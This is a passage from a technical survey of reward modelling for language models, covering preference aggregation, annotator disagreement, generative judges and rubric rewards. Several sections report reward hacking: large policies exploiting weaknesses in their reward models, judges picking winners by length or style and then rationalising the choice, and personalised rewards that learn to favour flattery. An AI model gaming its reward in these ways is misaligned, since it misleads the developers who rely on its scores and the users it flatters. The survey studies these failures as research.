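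A simplified version of the construction uses two features. Responses A, B and C have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority gives both features a weight of 1, so it ranks the responses A, B, C. A minority gives the first a weight of −1 and the second a weight of 0, so it ranks them C, B, A. The best-fitting scores for A, B and C are evenly spaced, such as 2, 1 and 0, and only a reward that ignores the second feature can produce them.

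Suppose we add a close copy of each response, with the copy of C at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups value this copy at 0.01 and C at 0, so everyone prefers the copy. The copies are so close to the originals that they barely change the fitted weights, and the reward model's score still depends almost entirely on the first feature. The copy of C is slightly worse than C on that feature, so it gets a lower score.

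The final layer of an ordinary reward model also computes a weighted sum, but training usually changes the layers below it, so the features are not fixed. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible rewards. It can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two if their parameters have a suitable limit. Their polynomial counterexample needs more responses as the degree rises, from 8 at degree 2 to 112 at degree 10.

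These proofs show that failures are possible, not that they are common. Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimous agreement becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. They think Pareto optimality matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, where a reward model that violates it could prefer a response that is both less helpful and more toxic. They show that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality under idealised conditions, including that the differences between compared responses are equally long and their directions evenly spread. This suggests that developers could reduce violations by choosing or reweighting comparisons, though majority consistency can still fail.

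Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms for linear rewards. It gives each response a point for every other response it beats by a majority. It then fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each position the highest-scoring remaining response that some linear reward could place there. It never ranks a response above one that everyone prefers. The rule needs estimates of which response in each pair the majority prefers and whether that preference is unanimous, but many preference datasets have only one label per pair. Ge and colleagues present the rule as a theoretical result and do not test it on language models.

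### How much average utility is lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much users lose, which axioms do not. It defines *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 2 means that users might get, on average, only half the benefit they could have had.

They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that the method has unlimited comparisons, and that a user prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$. Here $\beta$ measures how reliably users choose the response they value more, not the strength of the KL penalty. If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

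$$D = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

for every population when there are many possible responses. Nash learning achieves this limit. Without a KL penalty, the guarantee for RLHF is $D^2$.

| $\beta$ | Correct choices at the largest possible difference | Nash learning's distortion | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
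| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss grows as choices become more reliable because the logistic curve flattens at large utility differences. At $\beta=5$, suppose 20% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response, while the remaining 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. A and every other response then win about half their comparisons, so the labels don't favor A. But A's average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

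A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$, while Nash learning keeps the guarantee it has without the limit. In these cases, nearly every comparison involves a response that the reference model almost never gives. The reward model ranks the other responses mainly by how they compare with that one. Because the KL limit keeps the policy close to the reference model, training must choose among those other responses using these scores.

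This gives developers another reason to collect labels on the policy's own responses, as Apple and Anthropic have done. A fixed public reward model, like the one Amazon used for Rufus-Air, carries a greater risk of such a mismatch. When the compared responses come from the reference model itself, Gölz and colleagues know that RLHF's worst-case distortion under a KL limit is still at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, but they do not know how much higher it can be. All these figures are for the worst case, so they do not measure what ordinary users lose.

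### What pairwise labels cannot reveal

Anonymous pairwise labels do not contain enough information for a developer to find groups of annotators and correct for them. The table compares two populations that give identical labels on average.

| | Half rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A | All six rankings are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Each response's win rate against each other response | 50% | 50% |
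| People whose favourite is B | 0% | 33% |
| People who prefer B to C, among those who prefer A to B | 100% | 33% |

Anonymous pairwise comparisons reveal only the first row. Asking people to pick the best of three responses reveals the second, and linking two labels from the same person reveals the third.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people's utilities for a fixed set of items follow a joint normal distribution, so people who like one item may be more likely to like another. It proves that with three or more items, infinitely many such distributions produce the same pairwise labels. Having people choose the best of three items identifies the distribution, except for its zero point and scale. The number of questions needed does not grow exponentially with the number of items, according to MIT News' *When it comes to predicting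 people's preferences*.

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) report a similar result for hidden user preferences. Even with infinitely many users, finitely many binary comparisons per user cannot identify these preferences, but rankings of three or more responses can, even if they are incomplete.

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons cannot be used to identify the response with the highest average utility if there are at least two types of user and choice probabilities vary continuously with utility. A larger dataset or a better loss function does not solve this problem.

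An even split may also conceal people who have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous binary labels cannot separate lasting disagreement from forced choices by people who would have declined to choose. Asking the same people again can help. If $P_2$ is the chance that a person chooses A both times and $P_1$ the chance of choosing A once, the variance between people's choice probabilities is

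$$P_2 - P_1^2.$$

Asking each person to compare the same two responses twice makes it possible to estimate how much preferences vary between people. The variance in people's probability of choosing response A is the share who choose A both times minus the square of the share who choose it in a single round. For two equal camps with firm opinions, this is $0.50-0.25=0.25$. For people who toss a coin each time, it is $0.25-0.25=0$. The second answer has to be a fresh judgment, since people who remember their first answer may repeat it. Shirali and colleagues use labels linked by annotator to estimate a related variance and correct the DPO loss.

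Developers could collect this information fairly cheaply by keeping annotator identifiers, repeating some questions and allowing ties. InstructGPT's rankings already covered more responses than the theorems require, but OpenAI trained the reward model on pairs with no record of who had ranked them. Applying the results to new responses is harder. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas language models produce a vast range of outputs and change as developers collect data.

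### Evidence of real disagreement

Annotators are not a representative sample of users. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly young, and about nine in ten of those surveyed had a university degree. OpenAI also screened them for agreement with its own researchers, which may have excluded people with different values. NVIDIA's annotators were far more varied, but the company dropped the judgments furthest from the others, which reduces the effect of that variety.

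Researchers also cannot tell from demographic figures who holds which preference. They need a dataset that links each judgment to information about the person who made it. The PRISM alignment dataset (2024) does this for 1,500 people from 75 countries, who answered a survey about themselves and their values and then rated responses in conversations with 21 language models. Researchers can use it to test whether preferences differ between groups and whether a different mix of participants would favour a different model.

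Shirali and colleagues ran a larger test of the Borda count using 1,519 questions from 19 opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They estimated utilities for groups with different political leanings. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer for 136. For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the ranking.

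One survey question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When all four answers were sampled equally often, the Borda count ranked the third answer first, though it was only the second or third choice of every political group. The fourth answer, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility. These surveys record people's views about their own lives, not their judgments of chatbot responses, and the utilities come from a model of how people choose. The results show that the two methods can rank real opinions differently, but not how often this affects language models.

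### Scores that record disagreement

One remedy is a single reward model that predicts a distribution of scores, like the ordinal model described earlier. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested two versions, one that predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution and one that gives a probability to each of several fixed scores. These models are meant to represent disagreement that would remain even with unlimited data, whereas an ensemble measures uncertainty caused by limited data.

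One experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and trained reward models without indicating which criterion each label reflected. In the version that predicts a mean and variance for each response's score, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when training used only helpfulness labels and 77% when it used only harmlessness labels. With both, the figure fell to 53%, reflecting the conflict between the two criteria.

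The developer can also score responses cautiously by using a low percentile of the distribution, such as the 1st, instead of the mean. A response with a normal distribution of mean 2 and standard deviation 1 then scores −0.33, while one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 scores 0.53. The second response ranks higher because people disagree about it less.

The next table shows how often each reward model scored a harmful response higher than a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training.

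| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

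In the best case, the cautious scores roughly halved the failure rate but were about two points less accurate than the standard model. This remedy needs only a different output layer and no information about annotators. But Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of responses and did not train policies against them. A cautious score also penalises every divisive response, including those that are divisive for good reasons.

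### Separate reward models and the worst-off group

If developers know which group each annotator belongs to, they can train one reward model per group and average the scores. Shirali and colleagues consider this the practical way to maximise average utility, because it uses every label. This method requires extra training and storage for each group, and someone has to define the groups.

They also examined direct methods such as DPO. If every group labels the same pairs, a developer can keep only the unanimous ones. Because $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta)=e^{\Delta}$, the odds that all groups favour one response rather than the other are $e$ raised to the sum of their utility gaps. The unanimous labels therefore reveal the average utility. With more than three groups, however, any loss in the family they studied must discard every pair with any disagreement to find the best policy reliably.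 If each of ten groups were equally likely to favour either response, independently of the others, only 0.2% of pairs would remain.

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-label method with Llama 3 8B on prompts and responses from HH-RLHF. They simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The standard reward model matched the users' average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for the one trained on unanimous labels. For policies trained directly, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. They kept drawing simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real annotators.

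A developer may instead want to protect the group that fares worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proposes a *maximin* rule, which chooses the policy whose lowest group score is highest. Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons do not determine the zero point of each group's scores. Suppose group 1 scores two responses 3 and 1, and group 2 scores them 0 and 2. The lowest scores are 0 for the first response and 1 for the second, so maximin chooses the second. Adding 5 to both of group 2's scores changes none of its preferences, but the lowest scores become 3 and 1, so maximin now chooses the first.

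Chidambaram and colleagues use a rule that avoids this problem. Their method alternates between estimating each annotator's hidden type and training a language model for each type. It then combines these models into one policy that minimises the largest *regret* of any group, which is the amount the group loses compared with its own preferred policy. Adding a constant to a group's scores does not change its regret.

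In the earlier example, where 60% of users gain 1 from A and 40% gain 10 from B, this rule gives A one time in 11 and B the rest of the time. Both groups then have a regret of 0.91. The result would be the same if only 1% of users preferred B, because the rule doesn't depend on group size. It still compares strengths of preference between people, so a group with exaggerated scores would gain influence.

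*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats different groups' preferences as separate objectives and looks for policies that cannot be improved for one group without becoming worse for another. There can be many such policies, so a developer who wants to release only one still has to choose how to balance the groups.

### Personalised reward models

Users who want different things can also get different responses. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes a method that infers a hidden variable for each user and gives it to both the reward model and the policy. In the college admissions example, such a system could tell low-income students about the Pell Grant without mentioning it to everyone else.

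Personalisation needs evidence about each user, and a new user may have provided little. Users also should not always get what they prefer. For example, a personalised reward model would learn to reward flattery for someone who likes it. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be better where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

None of the published accounts of InstructGPT, Llama 2, Llama 3, Apple's models, Qwen3 and Rufus-Air describes personalised reward models, separate reward models for groups of users or a maximin rule. Companies may use such methods without reporting them, but the evidence for them comes from research experiments, often with simulated groups.

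### Choosing principles openly

Companies report using written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's rules for safe responses. These documents state some priorities directly, so people outside the company can criticise them. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles.

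Even with open principles, preferences still have to be combined, because people can disagree about which principles to adopt, how to interpret them and which should take priority when they conflict. A reward model trained on judgments under several principles also combines those judgments by the same Borda rule if its input does not include the principle used for each label. Open principles do let developers explain and revise part of the decision. Shirali and colleagues likewise regard how to combine preferences as a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

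### Values without a common scale

The remedies above mostly assume that each person could, in principle, score every response. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that some human values are incommensurable (they can't be measured on a common scale) and that a person may have no complete ranking of the options.

In 1986, the philosopher Joseph Raz described a test for whether two options are incomparable rather than equally good. Suppose a user asks for feedback on a poem about a dead parent. Response A is candid, response B is comforting, and the user considers neither better. Correcting a small mistake in A produces A+, which is clearly better than A. If A and B had equal scores, A+ would have to score higher than B. But the user may still consider neither A+ nor B better, and no set of scores can represent all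 three judgments.

One reply is that any choice of response trades one value against another. The policy has to answer the user somehow, and giving A+ more often than B favours candour over comfort in practice. Offering both versions, or asking which the user wants, is also a choice with drawbacks.

Developers cannot avoid the decision, as this reply says, but that does not show that a common scale exists. A person can choose candour in one case and comfort in another without giving the two fixed relative weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good tutor or adviser, and having the people affected negotiate those standards. A standard can rule out bad responses without ranking all the good ones. But if every acceptable response earned the same reward, training would not favour A+ over A.

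A pairwise preference model can represent this case by predicting that A+ beats A 90% of the time and that B wins half its comparisons with either. Under Nash learning without a KL penalty, any mixture of A+ and B is a solution, and no solution includes A. The policy still has to give A+ and B in some proportion, but the preferences do not determine which one.

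## Generative reward models and rubrics in current pipelines

For tasks that a program cannot check, some companies have replaced the scalar reward model with a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before giving a score or ranking. Training the policy still requires one number per response, so the main change is how that number is produced.

### How a generative judge produces a reward

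The developer gives the judge a prompt, one or more responses, and instructions for grading or comparing them. The judge writes an analysis and ends with a verdict in a fixed format, such as a score from 1 to 5 for each response. A program extracts the numbers, and the reinforcement learning algorithm uses them like scores from a scalar reward model.

An ordinary language model can act as the judge, but developers can also train a model to judge, usually using only preference pairs. The judge assesses each pair several times, and training rewards each assessment whose verdict matches the human label. This makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct verdicts more common, without anyone having to write example assessments.

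A generative judge can redo a calculation or go through a list of requirements in writing before it gives a verdict, while a scalar reward model has to fit that work into a single pass through the network. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) argues that scalar reward models are easy to hack and weak on complex problems because they do not reason. The team, mostly at Meta, trained a judge on problems with checkable answers, then used its comparisons of several responses as the reward. Policies trained this way did better in mathematics, physics and instruction following than policies trained with scalar reward models. A judge trained on fresh samples also beat GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that was given instructions but no such training.

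The advantage of generative reward models over scalar ones can be small. *SHE* (2025) describes a model that rates how well products match a shopper's search. On 13,000 test examples, reinforcement learning without a learned reward model gave an F1 score of 77.04. Adding a scalar reward model raised it to 77.31, and adding a generative one raised it to 77.66. The sampling error on a test of this size is roughly 0.4 points, so chance could explain the 0.35-point difference between the scalar and generative results.

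### DeepSeek-V4: one network for both roles

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with a learned reward model for open-ended requests such as creative writing. For the V4 models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek (2026) dropped scalar reward models. Programs and test cases still check tasks with checkable answers. For other tasks, the company prepared training data guided by rubrics (written lists of criteria) and had a generative reward model evaluate the policy's responses.

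The policy model both writes responses and judges them, and reinforcement learning trains the two abilities together. DeepSeek expects the model's problem-solving and reasoning skills to carry over to judging. It also reports needing only a minimal, varied set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning to new kinds of task.

Using one network as both policy and judge avoids a common mismatch, in which a small fixed reward model scores a policy that has become much stronger. But if the network has learned a false claim, it may include the claim in a response and then approve it when judging. Judges also tend to favor their own style, and here the judge generates every response. The human annotations are an outside check, but DeepSeek does not report how many there are.

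DeepSeek calls the scores highly robust and the performance superior, but its account of the method gives no figures for either claim. It does not compare the judge with a scalar reward model trained on the same annotations or with a separate judge of the same size, and it does not show what more human labels would add. V4's benchmark results cannot provide this evidence, because V4 also differs from its predecessors in architecture, data and the rest of its training.

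### Nemotron 3 Nano: a judge larger than the policy

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives a much fuller recipe. The policy has 31.6 billion parameters, with 3.2 billion active per token. NVIDIA trained the judge from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. Earlier in 2025, NVIDIA had trained scalar models on its HelpSteer3 preference data. It switched to generative reward models because several studies had found that they generalise better than Bradley–Terry models, which should make them harder to hack.

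The judge's training data combined HelpSteer3, synthetic safety examples, and a subset of the Chatbot Arena votes that allows commercial use. For each pair, the judge discusses the strengths and weaknesses of both responses. It then gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and gives the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6, where 1 means the first response is far better and 6 means the second is. Every pair appears in both orders to counter position bias.

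GRPO trains the judge with the reward

$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |P_{h1}-G_{h1}| - |P_{h2}-G_{h2}| - |P_r-G_r|,$$

where $P$ stands for the judge's numbers and $G$ for the correct ones, $h1$ and $h2$ are the helpfulness scores, and $r$ is the ranking score. $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. If the correct values are 4, 2 and 2 and the judge gives 4, 3 and 3, it is off by one point twice and gets a reward of −2. A plain preference label would only record that the judge had picked the right winner. This reward also tells it that it had underrated the difference.

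#### Sixteen comparisons instead of 120

During training, the policy generates 16 responses to each prompt. NVIDIA arranges them in a circle and compares each one with the next, so each response appears in two comparisons, once as the first response and once as the second. Its base reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. This method takes 16 judgments per prompt, or 2,048 for a batch of 128 prompts, while comparing every pair would take 120 per prompt, or 15,360 per batch.

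*RRC* (2026) describes another way to reduce the number of comparisons, by comparing every response with a few fixed anchor responses. With 16 responses and four anchors, this takes 64 judgments. All responses are compared with the same anchors, whereas in a circle each is compared with its own two neighbours.

The ranking score matters only when the judge gives both responses the same helpfulness score. The tie-break then changes the two scores to

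$$s_i + (3.5 - s_r) \quad\text{and}\quad s_j + (s_r - 3.5),$$

where $s_r$ is the ranking score and 3.5 is the middle of its scale. Suppose both responses score 4 and the ranking score is 2, so the judge favours the first. The scores become $4+1.5=5.5$ and $4-1.5=2.5$.

The tie-break can put two responses that the judge scores equally three points apart, further than two that it scores differently. If the judge had scored the responses 5 and 4 with the same ranking score of 2, no tie-break would apply and the gap would stay at 1.

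#### Length control

With this reward alone, responses grew quickly during training. Most of the extra length was in the policy's reasoning before its answer. The judge's input excludes that reasoning, so the policy was not padding its answers to get a higher reward. The longer reasoning seems to have improved the answers slightly, but NVIDIA considered most of it unnecessary for ordinary chat.

The company's correction compares lengths within each group of 16. For reasoning of length $\ell_i$, the weight is

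$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}},$$

which is 1 for the shortest and 0 for the longest. Subtracting the group's average weight and multiplying by 0.5 gives the adjustment to the reward. For a group of three with 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the adjustments are +0.21, +0.08 and −0.29. A second adjustment does the same for the length of the answer.

Because the adjustments add up to zero, a hard problem that needs long reasoning does not lower the rewards of the whole group. However, the adjustments do not depend on the absolute size of the differences, so lengths of 1,000, 1,010 and 1,040 tokens would lead to the same three adjustments.

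The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest answer can each earn an extra 0.5 reward, but only if that response's base reward reaches the 80th percentile of the group. This condition keeps the policy from learning to give short, poor answers. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra: stronger policies and stated principles

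NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a policy with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. As its policies grew larger and more capable, NVIDIA saw them exploit weaknesses in the reward model more often, especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable. Generative reward models with reasoning reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained.

NVIDIA gives no measurements of this trend. Gao and colleagues found otherwise in their gold reward model experiment, where policy size made little difference, but they compared only two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A 550-billion-parameter model that reasons at length may find flaws that neither of those could.

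NVIDIA responded by training a new judge on more data, starting from Ultra's supervised checkpoint. Unlike DeepSeek's judge, this one is separate from the policy, though both come from the same base model. If stronger policies need stronger judges, the reward model has to grow with every generation.

The new judge can also follow principles. If a developer supplies several, the judge gives two helpfulness scores and a ranking score for each principle, then forms an overall judgment. Without principles, it assesses general helpfulness and quality. After each round of training, the company tests the policy on internal chat benchmarks and prepares data aimed at the weaknesses it finds. It can change the principles between rounds without retraining the judge.

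The policy is trained only on the judge's overall scores. The judge may note that a response is accurate but rude, but the update depends on how it weighed accuracy against rudeness in the overall score.

### Rubric rewards

A rubric breaks a judgment into criteria that a judge can check one at a time. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, score a response $y$ with

$$s(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,v(c_k,y)}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)},$$

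where $v(c_k,y)$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $c_k$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. Critical criteria have a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1.

Suppose a user describes chest pain. A critical criterion requires advice to call an ambulance, a major one requires a list of possible causes, and a minor one requires plain language. A response that meets only the first scores 5/9, or 0.56. A response that meets only the other two scores 4/9, or 0.44. With equal weights, the second response would score higher, 0.67 to 0.33, so the weights determine which response the policy learns to give.

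Experts can write good rubrics, but a large dataset may need hundreds of them. *Rubricon* has a language model draft five rubrics for a prompt and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a stronger model's responses from a weaker model's. If 80% of the stronger model's responses meet a criterion and 30% of the weaker model's do, the criterion's value is 0.5. The method then adds criteria for requirements or faults that the draft missed. It removes criteria that an evasive response could meet and those that the weaker model meets clearly more often than the stronger one.

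Tkachenko and colleagues used these rubrics to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with GRPO on 1,204 health prompts. They tested it on 500 other prompts with criteria physicians wrote. The trained model scored 20.5% higher than the starting model and 4.5% higher than one trained with the best rival method for generating rubrics. The 4.5% lead is about 0.03 on a scale with a maximum of 1 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.04), and it persisted when two other language models did the grading. The experiment did not include a scalar reward model.

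The generated rubrics ranked responses only somewhat like the physicians' rubrics did, with a correlation of 0.39, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A reward can thus improve a policy while missing much of what experts look for, and the team recommends that experts review the generated criteria.

Yes-or-no criteria also produce many ties, which give the policy no training signal. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, found ties in 29% of the pairs in one test and 26% in another. They replace each yes or no with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". Two responses that both pass a criterion, one with probability 0.9 and one with 0.6, then get 0.8 and 0.2. In the first test, this put the better response ahead in 98 of 140 tied pairs, compared with 63 for random numbers. In the second, it did about as well as random numbers on tied pairs (68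 of 115 against 67) but changed far fewer of the verdicts that were already correct.

The same researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO against several kinds of reward.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 56.1 |
| RIFL, another rubric method | 61.9 |
| Skywork's scalar reward model | 63.0 |
| RM-R1, a generative judge | 63.2 |
| Rubric-ARROW without reinforcement learning | 63.6 |
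| Rubric-ARROW | 65.4 |

The scalar reward model, Skywork's 2024 version, beat one rubric method and nearly matched the generative judge. Skywork has since improved its model a great deal. Four of the six results in the average come from one test of following precise instructions, where explicit criteria should help most. On AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended requests, Rubric-ARROW and Skywork had nearly equal raw win rates (50.9% and 50.5%), but Rubric-ARROW led 49.3% to 45.6% after a correction for length.

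### When the written reasons do not support the verdict

A judge can pick the right response for the wrong reasons, because a preference pair has only two possible answers and random guessing is right half the time. This is rare in mathematics, where a faulty argument seldom reaches the one correct answer.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba measured how often judges' correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the judges' critiques with critiques that people had written for HelpSteer3. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Some flawed critiques contained errors, while others raised a trivial point and missed the main fault. The method agreed with people on 45 of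 49 checked examples, but it may overstate the problem, since a critique can be sound without matching what the human annotator mentioned.

Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that writes its own criteria, decides which response is better under each one, and then names an overall winner. The table shows the judge's results on HelpSteer3, measured against verdicts derived from human feedback.

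| Training | Correct overall verdicts | Correct verdicts on single criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Then rewards for the overall verdict | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Then rewards for both kinds of verdict, and guidance from reference rubrics | 76.7% | 65.8% |

After the second kind of training, the judge picked the better response more often but gave the right reasons less often. If training rewards only the overall verdict, a judge can pick a winner by its length or style and then fill in the criteria to match.

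Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a second model that judges each criterion separately, without access to the overall verdict. The judge receives an extra reward when its verdict on a criterion agrees with the second model's. About a third of the judge's verdicts on single criteria were still wrong, so developers who read a judge's reasons to find out what their policy is learning should check a sample against human assessments.

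Wang and colleagues at Alibaba instead reward critiques that resemble human ones. Human critiques are expensive, so the team also trained a scalar reward model to predict this reward for examples without them. It reads the pair and the critique and outputs a single number, which the team uses to train the generative reward model.

### Which limits remain

GRPO needs a single reward for each response, so the output of a generative judge or a rubric has to be reduced to one number. NVIDIA averages two helpfulness scores and adds the length terms, and a rubric's score is the weighted share of its criteria that the response meets. A generative judge therefore removes only the limits of scalar rewards that arise before this reduction.

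Written rubrics and lists of principles make criteria easier to find and change because developers can read and correct them. With a scalar reward model, developers have to infer the criteria from its scores. The benefit of written criteria is greater when developers supply them than when the judge writes its reasons after reaching a verdict, because those reasons often fail to support the verdict.

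Generalisation also seems to improve. On RM-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter judge from Chen and colleagues scored 75.7. The scalar reward models in their comparison scored between 52.5 and 68.3, though most or all of these date from 2024.

Using a rubric or a generative judge still involves weighting criteria against each other. The weights are explicit in a rubric but implicit in a judge's overall score. Scoring explicit criteria separately can let minor points outweigh a serious fault. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, two responses, one of them inaccurate, explain the difference between "birding" and "bird watching". RIFL's rubric included criteria for conciseness, organisation and neutral tone, and the inaccurate response passed most of them. It therefore got the higher total, even though the judge had marked it as inaccurate.

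Generative reward models also still combine the views of different people. NVIDIA trains its judge to predict one correct score for each response, so annotators' conflicting judgments still become a single target.

A judge that compares two responses at a time can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but a reward usually can't represent this cycle. Suppose all three responses have helpfulness scores of 4 and the judge prefers the winner by the same margin in each comparison. Under NVIDIA's tie-break, each response gets 5.5 in the comparison it wins and 2.5 in the one it loses, so all three average 4 and the policy learns nothing from the cycle.

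Reward hacking also remains a problem, as NVIDIA found with Ultra, and rubrics do not prevent it either. Jiang and colleagues used several reward models to choose the best of N responses to 100 prompts. When N exceeded eight, Skywork's scalar model made worse choices, as did Rubric-RM, an earlier rubric-based judge. Rubric-ARROW's choices kept improving over the range they tested.

### What a score costs

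The strongest argument for scalar reward models is that they use fewer resources than generative ones. The first two figures in the table come from *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, and the third comes from *RLBFF*, a 2025 paper in which NVIDIA trained both kinds of model on the same type of data.

| | Scalar or similar | Generative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
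| Time to score 1,000 public examples | 18.7 s | 92.5 s | 4.9 |
| Tokens written per judgment | 1 | about 900 | about 900 |
| Training, in hours on a machine with eight H100 processors | 24 | 512 | 21 |

The first two ratios differ so much partly because they come from different models and partly because both kinds of model also have to read the text. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens, each response has 800, and the judge writes 900. A scalar reward model processes 1,000 tokens per response. A judge that compares two responses reads 1,800 tokens and writes 900, or 2,700 in total. NVIDIA's circle uses one comparison per response, so a judge of the same size does 2.7 times as much computation as the scalar model. Comparing all pairs among 16 responses would take 7.5 comparisons per response, or about 20 times as much computation as the scalar model.

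Judges also tend to be larger, and computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters. In this example, Nano's judge, with 22 billion active parameters, would do about 7 times as much computation per response as an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, and Ultra's judge, with 55 billion, about 19 times as much. The difference in waiting time can be even greater, because a model reads its input in parallel but writes its output one token at a time.

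Shortening the assessments makes judging faster. Jiang and colleagues report that Rubric-ARROW took 28 seconds for 100 samples, while versions of RM-R1 took 171 to 382 seconds. Some of these timings come from another paper, so the conditions may have differed. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) compresses the judge's reasoning into a short series of internal states. When the researchers made this judge and an ordinary one take 50 steps each, their running times differed by less than 2%, so the speedup comes from taking fewer steps. But people cannot read the internal states directly, and turning them back into words is a separate process.

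Cost matters most when a system needs many scores. The survey recommends scalar models for filtering large datasets, choosing among many responses and guiding a search. It recommends reserving generative judges for uncertain, important or top-ranked cases.

### Where scalar models still do well

Some benchmark results also favour scalar models, though which kind scores higher depends on the benchmark. Skywork-Reward-V2 outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro on RewardBench 2 despite having only 8 billion parameters. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 93.8 on RewardBench, while their own 8-billion-parameter judge scored 87.2. On RM-Bench, their judge scored higher, with 75.7 against 67.3 for the Skywork model.

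The same researchers used several reward models to choose training pairs for DPO. Policies trained on the Skywork model's choices averaged 47.1 on two tests of open-ended requests, compared with 46.9 for the team's 4-billion-parameter judge and 48.8 for the 8-billion-parameter judge. The larger judge's lead is modest given the extra computation it requires.

Developers can also get more out of a scalar reward model than its score. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, use the network's last hidden state, which can differ clearly between two responses even when their scores are almost equal. Their method finds responses to the same prompt with similar hidden states and moves their scores closer together, on the assumption that part of the difference is noise. If $r$ is the list of scores, the new scores are

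$$\tilde r = (I+\lambda L)^{-1}r,$$

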